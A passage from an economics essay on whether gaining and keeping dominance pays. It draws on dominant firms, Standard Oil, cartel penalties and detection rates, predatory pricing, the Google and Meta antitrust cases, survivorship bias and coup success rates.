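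A dominant firm may lose market share because letting rivals in is more profitable than keeping them out. Suppose it can earn $100 million a year by charging a high price, but the high price attracts competitors who reduce its profits by 10% each year. Alternatively, it can charge a low price that keeps competitors out and earn $40 million a year forever. If the first profits arrive now and the firm discounts future money at 8% a year, the high price is worth $600 million today and the low price $540 million, even though annual profits at the high price will halve within seven years. If competitors reduced profits by 20% a year instead, the high price would be worth only about $386 million, and the low price would be more profitable.

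Economists call this trade-off dynamic limit pricing. *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) applied the theory to 42 American manufacturers that had once dominated their markets. In the paper's simulations, firms protected by higher barriers to entry generally earned more and gave up market share more slowly. The profits and declines of the 42 firms largely fitted the theory. This does not prove that the firms gave up share deliberately, because firms losing to better rivals would have declined too. But it does mean that a falling market share is poor evidence that dominance did not pay.

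### Luck or lasting advantage

Twenty years at the top can seem long or short, depending on what one expected. This problem affected Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), a study of how long high profit rates last. According to Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (2004), Mueller acknowledged that his conclusion about the degree of persistence rested on a subjective judgement.

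Sutton therefore worked out how long leaders would last by luck alone, assuming that the gap between the top two firms changes at random each year, with no tendency to widen or close. Chance produces longer leads than most people expect. If two players each score a point when a fair coin lands on their side, there is about a 35% chance that one of them will never be behind in 20 tosses.

He compared this with market shares in 45 Japanese industries, most of them from 1974 onwards. Japan suited the test because mergers among leading firms were rare there. Starting from the fifth year of data, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 of the 45 industries. The benchmark predicted about 15 industries, but anything from 9 to 19 would have been consistent with chance.

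A second test covered the 18 industries where the top two firms had swapped places early enough to observe what followed. If the two firms were equally capable from then on, about nine of these industries should have had another swap in the second half of the remaining years. Only five did, and a number that low would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Together the tests suggest that leaders had a small advantage beyond luck, but the evidence is not strong.

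Sutton doubted that the advantage had a single cause. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but rivals copied the successful ones so quickly that market shares hardly moved. Cash register technology also changed fast, but shares in that market swung widely as one firm after another pulled ahead. Japanese brewers' shares stayed stable through years of competition over packaging, until Asahi launched a new dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second.

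### Friends in government

Political protection seems to help large firms stay large. In *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?*, Faccio and McConnell identified the 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries around 1910 and found that only 13.6% were still in the top 20 in 2018. Between 2000 and 2018, 43.8% of the largest firms kept their place.

Those figures imply that the list lost an average of about 1.8% of its remaining firms a year over the century and 4.5% a year in the recent period. The higher recent rate doesn't necessarily mean turnover has sped up. The weakest firms tend to drop out early, so a longer period will usually show a lower average rate.

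Faccio and McConnell counted a firm as politically connected if a senior officer, director or major shareholder was a member of parliament or a government minister. Between 2000 and 2018, connected firms were more than twice as likely as others to remain among the largest, although they were no more profitable or productive. Over the century, innovation made little difference to whether firms stayed among the largest. Connections mainly helped in countries that restricted both foreign trade and foreign investment. If a country was open to either, foreign competitors could still displace a well-connected firm.

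Connected firms may have had other advantages, so Faccio and McConnell also looked at Italy, where the fall of the fascist regime in 1943–44 cut many firms' political ties. The firms that lost their connections became much more likely to lose their dominant positions. This is better evidence, though firms close to the regime may have suffered in other ways from its fall. The result also fits Tullock's view that contests for monopoly are mostly about government privileges.

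The OECD working paper *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* uses European data from 15 countries between 2000 and 2019 to measure how often market leaders change, how stable their ranking is and how much their market shares move. It finds little overall change in how open leaders are to challenge, but some signs of declining dynamism.

### The great merger wave

Many American firms tried to become dominant by merging with competitors. Lamoreaux (2019) writes in *The Problem of Bigness* that about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904. By a conservative estimate, about a third of these combinations started with more than 70% of their market, and half with more than 40%.

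In her 1985 book on the merger movement, Lamoreaux traced many of the mergers to price wars in industries with expensive machinery. A mill that has already paid for its equipment will keep running at any price that covers labour and materials, even if it never recovers the cost of the equipment. When demand collapsed in the depression of the 1890s, such firms cut prices to keep their plants busy. They tried to agree on prices, but each had an incentive to undercut the others, which merging removed.

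When a merged firm raised its price, any firm outside the merger could charge slightly less and expand. The merged firm then had to buy that rival, cut its own price or lose customers. Its initial market share was likely to shrink unless something else kept rivals out, such as control of raw materials or a cost advantage.

In 1921, Arthur Dewing examined 35 of the mergers and found that the separate firms had together earned nearly a fifth more before merging than the merged companies averaged over the next ten years. Shaw Livermore followed a larger group into the early 1930s and in 1935 judged about half of them successes and about two in five failures.

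Both results can be true, because a merged company can survive and pay dividends while earning less than its parts once did. Dewing's comparison may also make the mergers look worse than they were, because promoters had good reason to arrange them after unusually profitable years. But the firms merged to escape ruinous competition, and far fewer should have failed if dominance had reliably brought high profits.

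### Standard Oil

Lamoreaux puts Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry at about 4% at the start of the 1870s and 90% by the end. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, took advantage of the South Improvement Company, an alliance between railroads and a few chosen refiners. The railroads planned to give these refiners a discount on their own oil shipments and pay them part of what their competitors paid for shipping. Oil producers revolted and the plan never came into force, but for several months it looked as if refiners outside it would be ruined. During that time Rockefeller persuaded other refiners in Cleveland to sell him their businesses, at prices that many of them thought too low. Standard was then big enough to demand discounts from the railroads on its own, which helped it buy most of the remaining refiners.

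Historians disagree about how much of this success came from exclusion. Lamoreaux accepts Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein's finding that Standard had no initial efficiency advantage large enough to explain its rise. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* replies that railroads commonly gave discounts to large shippers, that Rockefeller was a leading refiner before he received any, and that he cut costs relentlessly. Both accounts can be partly right, but efficiency alone does not explain why Standard should receive a payment when its competitors shipped oil.

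Standard stayed dominant for more than thirty years, though its share declined. The figures in the table are from Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*.

| Standard Oil's US share | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70% in 1906, 64% in 1911 |
| Kerosene sales | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline sales | – | 85% | 66% |
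| Fuel oil sales | – | 85% | 31% |
| Lubricant sales | – | 40% | 55% |

Standard's dominance eroded mostly because of new oilfields. It had built its position when nearly all American crude oil came from Pennsylvania, and it could not control every pipeline and refinery once drillers found oil in Texas, Oklahoma and California. It bought only about 10% of the oil from the Gulf Coast, partly because Texas was pursuing one of its affiliates under antitrust law and partly because the local crude yielded little kerosene, the product Standard most wanted. But that crude made good fuel oil, and newcomers such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company built complete businesses on it. Williamson and colleagues also blame Standard for responding slowly or wrongly to new products and markets.

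In *Who's Afraid of Standard Oil?*, Khan (2021) argues that the relevant market was the whole world, where Standard Oil had only a 14% share in 1909. But until that year a tariff protected the American market from foreign oil, so American customers could not easily turn to foreign suppliers.

Standard Oil grew even as its share of the industry fell. American refinery output grew about eight and a half times between the late 1870s and 1909. If Standard's output moved in line with its share of capacity, it refined roughly six times as much oil in 1909 as it had thirty years earlier.

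In May 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that Standard Oil had illegally monopolised the oil industry and ordered it to split up, which produced 34 companies. Standard's owners received shares in all of them and so still owned the same businesses, whereas a ruler who lost power would often have been exiled or imprisoned. According to the Cato Institute, Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million at the time of the ruling to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

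The break-up may not have caused that increase. Demand for gasoline was soaring as Americans bought cars, and Rockefeller had never listed the company on the stock exchange, so investors may previously have undervalued it. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) tested several explanations of this kind and found them inadequate. It also found that the main events in the case had no clear effect on the company's share price, and concluded that investors had expected the break-up to be ineffective. The Indiana company, one of those created by the break-up, did gain from its independence. After the split, it went ahead with a plan that Standard's headquarters had dismissed as "foolhardy", to use a process that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel.

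Standard Oil paid its owners well. The Timaru Herald (1907), a New Zealand newspaper, reported court testimony that the company made profits of $490 million between 1899 and 1906 and paid out $303 million in dividends. Some of this came from market power. When the US Industrial Commission asked John Archbold, a senior Standard executive, whether the company's power let it charge more than competitive prices, he replied, "Well, I hope so" (*John D. Archbold's Statement on the Prices the Standard Receives*, 1900).

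Rockefeller's alternative to dominance was to run a large refinery in a competitive industry. If Granitz and Klein are right, that was worth fairly little, because refiners were competing so hard on price that they had tried and failed to form a cartel. If Standard's defenders are right about its efficiency, it would have made good profits without dominance, so dominance added less. Even then, an ordinary competitor would have struggled to match its profits over three decades. Standard Oil therefore passes all five tests from its owners' point of view, although its success probably depended on moving before there was any federal antitrust law.

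### How long dominance must last

A firm does not need permanent dominance to recover what it spent on getting there. Suppose dominance brings one unit of extra profit at the end of each year, the interest rate is *r*, and there is a chance *h* each year that the firm loses its position for good. Let *V* be the value of being dominant today. After a year the firm collects its one unit and, with probability 1 − *h*, still has a position worth *V*. Discounting by a year's interest gives

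*V* = (1 + (1 − *h*)*V*) / (1 + *r*)

which simplifies to

*V* = 1 / (*r* + *h*)

The table shows the most a firm should pay for dominance, measured in years of extra profit and assuming an interest rate of 8%.

| Half of leaders fall within | Chance of falling each year | Most worth paying, in years of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years, as for dictators | 18% | 3.9 |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 7.3 |
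| 52 years | 1.3% | 10.7 |
| Never | 0% | 12.5 |

At the shortest half-life that Golder and colleagues found, dominance is still worth nearly 60% as much as if it lasted forever, because distant profits are worth little today. A firm that gives up five years of extra profit to win a market can therefore expect to gain overall, provided that leading the market brings extra profit. If it gives up eight years' worth, it needs a more durable lead. These figures leave out the risk of failing to win the market and any fines or damages.

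The gains also depend on when someone becomes an owner. Rockefeller and his partners bought out their rivals cheaply and owned Standard throughout its rise. In the later merger wave, the owners of the separate firms knew a combination needed them and could hold out for a better price. Promoters took their fees at the start. People who bought shares in the new combinations often paid in advance for monopoly profits, and lost money if those profits didn't last.

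## Whether cartels and exclusion pay after the penalties

Unlike Standard Oil during its rise, a firm that fixes prices or shuts out rivals today risks fines, damages claims and court orders to change how it does business. Whether it still profits depends on how much extra it earns, how long this lasts, how likely the authorities are to catch it and how much it then has to pay. Economists have estimated all of these for cartels, but most of the evidence on shutting out rivals comes from individual cases.

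### How long cartels last

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels tend to collapse because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Suppose four equal firms share $40 million a year in cartel profit. A cheat might take the whole $40 million for one year, after which the cartel collapses and the extra profit ends. A loyal member gets $10 million a year, starting now, which is worth $135 million at an interest rate of 8% if the cartel lasts. Cheating therefore pays only for a firm that discounts future profit at more than 33% a year, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy.

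Many cartels last for years. Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, while some lasted for decades. New competitors and disputes over how to share the profits ended cartels more often than cheating did.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Almost 80% ended when the authorities intervened, though this share is high partly because every cartel in the sample was eventually convicted. About a sixth had already broken up through cheating or outside competition. In the market for vitamin B6, for example, Chinese producers' share rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave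 up the following year.

About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Cartels with a nearly bankrupt member were also less stable, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Some of the interventions were a form of cheating, in which a member reported its own cartel. Since 1993 the United States has offered automatic amnesty from criminal penalties to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins, and the European Union has a similar policy. When the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over a vitamins cartel, it reported another cartel, in the feed additive methionine, which no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did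 not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

It is less clear how much amnesty shortens the life of cartels. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* examined more than 500 American price-fixing cases from 1961 to 2013 and found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect. Cartels did break up more often when real interest rates were high.

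### What cartels gain and how often they are caught

The overcharge is the amount a cartel adds to the price customers would otherwise have paid. *Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande, 2019) used 1,705 estimates of overcharges, some for cartels as far back as the eighteenth century. The median was 23%, so a typical cartel would charge $123 for something that would otherwise cost $100. The mean was about 49%, because a few cartels raised prices much more.

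These estimates come from court rulings, official reports and historical studies that used different methods. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025), in *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines*, warn of several possible biases, including that researchers may be more likely to publish large overcharges than small ones. They cite a reanalysis that corrected for such biases and put the typical overcharge at about 16%.

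The chance of being caught is much harder to estimate, since nobody has a list of the cartels that escaped detection. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the lifespans of cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted to estimate that the chance of indictment was at most 13–17% a year. Many later researchers treated about 15% as the actual chance.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, explain why that was a mistake. The lifespans of discovered cartels show how often cartels end, but a cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because it falls apart. If 17% of cartels end each year, as Harrington and Wei estimate, the authorities might be catching 15% while 2% collapse, or the reverse. Either would produce the same lifespans. So the 15% figure is an upper limit on the yearly chance of being caught, and the true chance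 could be far lower.

### The dispute over whether cartels pay

Connor and Lande reason that a penalty deters a cartel only if it exceeds the expected gain divided by the chance of having to pay. In the example given with their earlier paper, *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, a cartel that expects to overcharge customers by $100 and has a one-in-three chance of being caught would be deterred only by a penalty of more than $300.

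"Cartels as Rational Business Strategy: Crime Pays" assumes that the authorities catch and convict 25–30% of cartels at some point. With a 23% overcharge, the penalty needed to deter a cartel would then be about 77–92% of its total sales. The paper adds up the penalties imposed on 75 international cartels in the United States: fines on firms and individuals, settlements with customers, and time in prison or under house arrest, valued at $6 million a year. The total was only 9–21% of the amount needed to deter the cartels. The penalty was about high enough in just two of the 75 cases.

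The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost management time and damage to the firm's reputation, which would lower the estimate of cartels' profits. It also leaves out the interest cartels earn on their gains before they pay penalties, often years later, which would raise it. Connor and Lande think the omitted costs are usually small, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, reached a very different conclusion about Europe. They treat a cartel as something its members decide to continue or abandon each year. Let *g* be a firm's extra profit from another year of collusion, *a* the chance of being caught that year and *F* the fine. Another year brings *g* and an expected fine of *aF*, so the firm should stop when

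*F* > *g* / *a*

By this test, the European Commission's fines between 2005 and 2010 were high enough on average, though they varied a lot. In the published version of the paper, Allain and colleagues claimed only that fines deterred cartels "in a significant number of cases".

The two formulas give the same answer when they use the same facts. If a share *h* of cartels ends each year, the average cartel lasts 1/*h* years and earns *g*/*h* in total. The chance that the authorities ever catch it is *a*/*h*. Connor and Lande's rule divides the total earnings by this chance, which again gives *g*/*a*.

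The dispute is mostly about the numbers, especially *a*, the yearly chance that a cartel is caught. According to Harrington and Wei, work on both sides of the debate has used a figure of about 15%. Deterring a firm that gains $10 million a year would then take a fine of about $67 million. But if 17% of cartels end each year and the authorities ever catch only 25–30% of them, the yearly chance of being caught is 4–5%, and the fine would have to be $200 million or more.

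Under the assumptions most favourable to the critics, a 15% annual chance of being caught and overcharges about 30% lower, American penalties would be roughly 50–90% of the necessary level rather than 9–21%. Both sides may also be right about the cases they studied. Connor and Lande studied cartels convicted in the United States between 1990 and 2005, while Allain and colleagues looked at Europe when fines were rising sharply. Haucap and colleagues find that overcharges in the EU seem to have fallen after the Commission adopted tougher rules for calculating fines in 2006, which suggests that firms respond to penalties.

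Even the cartels that authorities catch usually seem to keep most of the money they make from overcharging. Haucap and colleagues compare penalties with overcharges in a database of 1,304 cases from around the world.

| Sector | Penalties as a share of overcharges, median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 40% | 293% |
| Industrial inputs | 30% | 223% |
| Capital goods | 12% | 21% |
| Generic consumer goods | 14% | 253% |
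| Differentiated consumer goods | 11% | 235% |
| Services and construction | 17% | 67% |

The means are much higher because a few cartels paid many times what they had gained. Cartel Damage Claims' *Connor and Lande data* traces the high average for fines by national authorities in the EU largely to two extreme cases. The company earns its money from cartel victims' claims, so it has an interest in showing that fines are too low, but the medians from Haucap and colleagues also suggest that they are.

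### One cartel, worked through

Suppose a firm sells $100 million of a product a year at the cartel price, and $15 million of that is overcharge. If the cartel lasts six years, the firm gains $90 million on sales of $600 million.

Haucap and colleagues report an earlier finding that fines and damages together came to 4.9% of an international cartel's sales at the median and 18.9% on average. For this firm that would be $29 million or $113 million. If it instead paid the American starting point for a fine, 20% of sales or $120 million, and repaid customers the full $90 million overcharge, the total would be $210 million.

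| Total penalty if caught | Expected net gain with a 30% chance of being caught | With a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $29 million | $81 million | $72 million |
| $113 million | $56 million | $22 million |
| $210 million | $27 million | −$36 million |

With the median penalty, the firm makes $61 million even if the authorities catch it, which is more than it would make by competing normally. Its break-even chance of escaping is therefore below zero. A coup plotter almost never has such a good bet. With the harshest penalty, the firm needs at least a 57% chance of escaping to break even.

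The example leaves out sales lost to the higher price and the possibility that the cartel fails to raise prices. It also treats penalties paid years later as if the firm paid them immediately, which makes them look heavier than they are.

### Price wars against rivals

A firm may instead try to get rid of its competitors. In predatory pricing, it sells below cost until they leave the market or sell their businesses, then raises its prices. The economist John McGee argued in a 1958 article on the Standard Oil case that predatory pricing is usually irrational.

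Suppose a firm with 80% of a market cuts its price below cost. It loses $800 for every $200 its smaller rivals lose, because it sells four times as much as they do. The rivals can close temporarily and reopen when prices recover. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody else may buy their factories cheaply and start competing. McGee thought it would make more sense to buy the rivals at the outset and avoid the losses. After reading the trial record, he concluded that Standard Oil had mostly done this and had not relied on predatory pricing.

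But a price war can also make rivals cheaper to buy. Malcolm Burns tested this in a 1986 article on the American Tobacco Company, which bought 43 competitors between 1891 and 1906. American Tobacco used "fighting brands", cheap products aimed at a particular rival's customers. Burns estimated that its alleged predation significantly lowered the prices it paid for the companies it attacked. It also paid less for companies that sold peacefully, apparently because they had seen what happened to the others.

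McGee's argument leaves out that second effect. Suppose a small tobacco company could get $500,000 for its business in normal times, but only $100,000 after a price war. If American Tobacco offers $300,000, the owner should accept whenever the chance of a war is above one half. Suppose also that a war costs American Tobacco $800,000. Spending that much to save a few hundred thousand dollars on one purchase would lose money, but if one war persuades ten other owners to accept $200,000 less each, it saves $2 million.

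The economist Reinhard Selten identified a problem with this reasoning, which he called the chain-store paradox. When only one rival is left, the dominant firm has no reason to fight because there is nobody else to frighten. The last rival knows this and holds out. Fighting the second-last rival would therefore not impress the last one, so the firm has no reason to do that either, and the same logic applies to every earlier rival, back to the first. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty can change this. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the firm likes fighting, or has such low costs that it can fight cheaply, the firm has reason to fight early to keep them unsure.

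Burns's evidence shows that predation can pay, but not that it usually does. He studied only American Tobacco, and the firms it attacked may have been weaker in ways his estimates did not fully capture. The company also faced little punishment at the time, although the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, as it did Standard Oil's.

American law later moved towards McGee's view. In 1986 the Supreme Court said that predatory pricing schemes were "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Since 1993 a company suing over predatory pricing has had to show that its rival priced below cost and was likely to recover the losses later. This rule protects honest price cuts, which benefit customers, but it also lowers the legal risk for a firm that cuts prices to build a reputation for fighting rivals.

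### Google and Meta

The biggest recent American cases are about other ways of keeping rivals out. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. Google handled about 90% of American searches, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. These contracts made it hard for rivals to reach enough users to improve.

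The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. The order included no fine. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose about 9% the next day, which suggests that investors had feared a much worse ruling. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

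In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology: the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. The Justice Department asked her to order Google to sell the exchange. At closing arguments that November, she worried about how long a sale would take.

Meta, which owns Facebook, won the case over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying them, and wanted the court to undo both purchases. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because the company now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

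Boasberg had to decide whether Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, 13 years after it bought Instagram, so the ruling does not show that the purchases were harmless when Meta made them. Meta kept any extra profit that buying a rival brought it in the intervening years, though there may have been little to gain if the market would have changed quickly anyway.

The European Commission relies more on fines. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion, or about $3.5 billion, for favouring its own advertising exchange since at least 2014. In 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion over restrictions on makers of Android phones, and a court later reduced that fine to about €4.1 billion.

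These are among the largest competition fines in history, but the 2025 fine equalled less than two weeks of Alphabet's 2024 profit of about $100 billion. It would be fairer to compare the fine with the extra profit from the conduct itself, but nobody outside the company knows that figure. Spread over 11 years, the fine comes to about $320 million a year, so Google still gained if favouring its own exchange earned it more than that in extra profit each year. The Android fine was heavier relative to profit, at about two months of the company's 2018 total.

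Ordering a firm to change how it does business can cost it far more than a fine. In the earlier example, a dominant firm with a 5.6% yearly chance of losing its position had a lead worth about 7.3 years of extra profit. If a court order raises that chance to 15%, the lead is worth only 4.3 years, so the order costs the firm as much as a fine of three years' extra profit. The order has this effect only if it helps competitors. The Commission also ordered Google to stop favouring its own exchange, which may cost the company more than the €2.95 billion fine.

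### Who pays

The leaders of a failed coup usually suffer most from its failure, but when the authorities punish a company, most of the loss falls on its shareholders, including people who bought their shares after the misconduct ended. Earlier shareholders may have collected the profits and sold. Even current shareholders often lose little. Connor and Lande cite a study in which share prices fell by less than 1% on average when the authorities announced price-fixing fines.

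The managers who chose to collude may escape punishment. Nobody went to prison in 48 of the 75 cartels that Connor and Lande studied. The two describe how collusion can tempt a division head who is about to be fired over poor profits. Such a manager's alternatives look bad, and any later fine on the company would fall mostly on other people.

Suppose collusion earns that manager an extra $300,000 a year for six years, or $1.8 million. If the authorities catch 30% of cartels and jail the manager in 36% of those cases, the chance of prison is about 11%. At Connor and Lande's value of $6 million for a year in prison, a one-year sentence has an expected cost of about $650,000, so collusion still pays. A three-year sentence has an expected cost of just over $1.9 million, which is more than the manager gains. Prison can therefore deter a manager even when it adds little to the total penalty on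 the cartel. Connor and Lande also want prosecutors to stop companies from rehiring convicted price-fixers, paying their fines or compensating them for time in prison.

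## How selection and survivorship distort the record

Economists mostly study cartels that the authorities caught, and coup lists and company histories are also incomplete. Seeking power can look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases are missing. Some scholars argue that even a complete list of attempts would not settle whether seizing power is worthwhile. People choose when to try, so the success rate may mostly reflect how good the odds had to be before they would take the risk.

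### Plots that never became attempts

Many coups fail before anyone acts openly, because an informer talks or the police arrest the ringleaders. Counting the 281 conspiracies on the Cline Center's list as failures lowers the success rate from about 54% to 41%.

The relevant success rate depends on how far a plot has got. About 76% of the plots on the list became open attempts, and about 54% of those succeeded. The better estimate is therefore 41% (0.76 × 0.54) for an officer whom plotters have just invited to join, and 54% once the attempt has begun. At the 41% rate, and with the earlier estimate that 56% of winners escape punishment, about 23 of every 100 plots would succeed and leave the winners unpunished.

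When researchers search more thoroughly for coups, the events they add tend to be failures. In early 2024 the Cline Center's list had 1,000 events, 443 of them successes. Two later revisions added 161 events, mostly by re-examining cases in other scholars' datasets. The number of successes rose by only 29, while attempts and conspiracies together rose by 132. Failures are easier to miss because a successful coup changes the government and is widely reported, while a foiled plot may get a paragraph in one newspaper. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, so it probably still misses some foiled plots. If it has missed as many conspiracies as it has found, the success rate is about 33%.

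Some recorded coup plots may be invented, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) separates plotted coups from alleged ones. Plotters who quietly give up are missing from every list, but they shouldn't be counted as failures, because they keep roughly what they would have had without plotting.

How a study treats conspiracies can also change its apparent findings. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, used an earlier version of the Cline Center's data and counted years in which a country had a coup event. Of 839 such years, 45% included a success. They classed 198 cases as weak because the plots were conspiratorial, and all 198 failed. Without those cases, the success rate would be 59%. They took this as a sign that coups with few participants fail. But the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" as the name of an outcome, so much of the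 100% failure rate probably comes from the labels, since a small conspiracy that succeeded would normally be listed as a realized coup.

### Learning from survivors

The same problem is worse in business, because companies that fail often disappear along with their records. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed how managers can learn the wrong lessons as a result. Anyone who looks at existing firms sees only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those.

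Suppose 100 firms follow a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one. Of the bold firms, 20 survive and earn 10 each. Of the cautious firms, 90 survive and earn 3 each. The rest go out of business and earn nothing.

| Strategy | Firms that start | Firms that survive | Average earnings of survivors | Average earnings of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Cautious | 100 | 90 | 3 | 2.7 |

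A manager who studies the survivors will conclude that bold strategies do more than three times as well as cautious ones. The last column, where cautious strategies do better, is a more useful guide for a manager choosing a strategy today.

Denrell's point holds even when risk doesn't change average earnings. Suppose each bold firm has an even chance of earning 10 or losing 10, and each cautious firm earns nothing. Both strategies earn zero on average. But if the firms that lose 10 close down, the remaining bold firms all earn 10, and boldness looks better than caution. Denrell argues that, for the same reason, putting all of a firm's resources into one project will look better than spreading them, and acting on poor information may look better than acting on good information.

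In an interview for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky 2004), Denrell said the idea came to him in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since someone who gives up early, or can't raise money, never loses very much. Better records would not correct a second bias he described, which is that people tend to call the same decision visionary if it works and reckless if it doesn't.

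A young officer in the Sahel may learn about coups mainly from the colonels who succeeded, because they appear on television as heads of state while those who failed are dead, abroad or in prison. The officer may conclude that coups succeed because plotters are bold, secretive and willing to betray a superior, but most unsuccessful plotters had the same traits.

Judging dictators by those in power today also makes their reigns seem much longer than they are on average, because rulers who last longer are more likely to be in office on any given day. If, over 60 years, one ruler holds power for 30 years and ten others hold it for three years each, the average reign is about five and a half years. But on a randomly chosen day there is an even chance that the 30-year ruler is in office, so the ruler in office that day will have an average total reign of 16.5 years.

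Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that those who last longest are not always the most skilful. In their model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall if luck carries over from one year to the next and is occasionally enormous. The last few survivors are then mostly people who had extraordinary luck. A dictator who has ruled for 30 years is therefore not necessarily a better example to copy than one who has ruled for ten.

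### Plotters choose their moment

Even a record that included every failed plot would not be a random sample of coup opportunities, because plotters choose when to act. In Capozza's model (*When Coups Win*, 2026), a core group of plotters waits and moves as soon as the prospects justify the risk. The success rate therefore measures how plotters weigh the rewards of winning against the risks of failure, not how weak the government is.

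Suppose plotters in two countries wait until they have a 50% chance of success before attempting a coup. In the first country the government is fragile, and the odds reach 50% about every two years. In the second the government is strong, and they reach 50% once in 20 years. The first country will have ten times as many coup attempts, but in both countries about half will succeed.

Regimes roughly follow this pattern. The table uses figures for 1950–2023 from Zhu, who combined Powell and Thyne's coup list with data on regimes.

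| Regime | Years of rule | Coup attempts | Attempts per 100 years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant-party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 52% |

Coup attempts were more than seven times as frequent under military regimes as in democracies, but slightly less likely to succeed. If weak regimes were simply worse at defeating coups, attempts against them should succeed more often. Capozza says the same reasoning explains why the success rate has barely changed while coup attempts have become much rarer.

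The success rate varies by country, though. In the same data, plotters succeeded in nine of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of 13 straight failures would be about one in 8,000. Venezuelan plotters must have had unusually little to lose, or kept overrating their chances.

If Capozza is right, a 50% success rate doesn't show whether attempting a coup is worthwhile. Suppose winning is worth 10 and failing −10, so an attempt with even odds is worth 0 on average. Whether it was a good idea depends on what the plotter would have had without attempting it.

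| Value of staying put | Break-even odds | Average gain from an attempt with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 30% | 4 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | −2 |

Capozza's plotters are in the middle row. They move as soon as the odds of success reach the break-even point, so on average they do no better than if they had not tried. Plotters in the top row do well. A lost war or a president's sudden illness might raise their odds to 50% when they needed only 30%. Plotters in the bottom row have misjudged their chances, which is easy to do in a small group that can't ask outsiders for advice. A list of attempts and results would look the same in all three cases.

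Sudden jumps in the odds of success are a difficulty for Capozza's argument, because the success rate equals the break-even odds only if the odds rise gradually and plotters act as soon as they reach that level. If opportunities instead came at random, with every chance of success from 0 to 100% equally common, plotters who took all those above a break-even point of 50% would succeed 75% of the time. Secrecy gives plotters some reason to act quickly, since the longer they wait, the more likely someone is to inform on them. More generally, well-informed plotters should succeed at least as often as their break-even odds require, so a 50% success rate means that those odds average 50% or less.

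Capozza's model also explains why undecided people may take sides. The winners of a coup purge the losers, so someone who expects a purge may prefer to strike first. But plotters who seem too vindictive will struggle to recruit anyone, because their own allies may be purged next.

### Presidents, colonels and civil wars

Capozza's reasoning could explain why self-coups succeed about 80% of the time and ordinary coups about half the time. If winning is still worth 10 and failure −10, a colonel for whom staying put is worth 0 needs a 50% chance of success. A president who already holds power and can expect a comfortable retirement might value staying put at 6, and then needs a chance of (6 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 80%. On this account, presidents succeed more often because they have more to lose and so attempt coups only when success is more likely.

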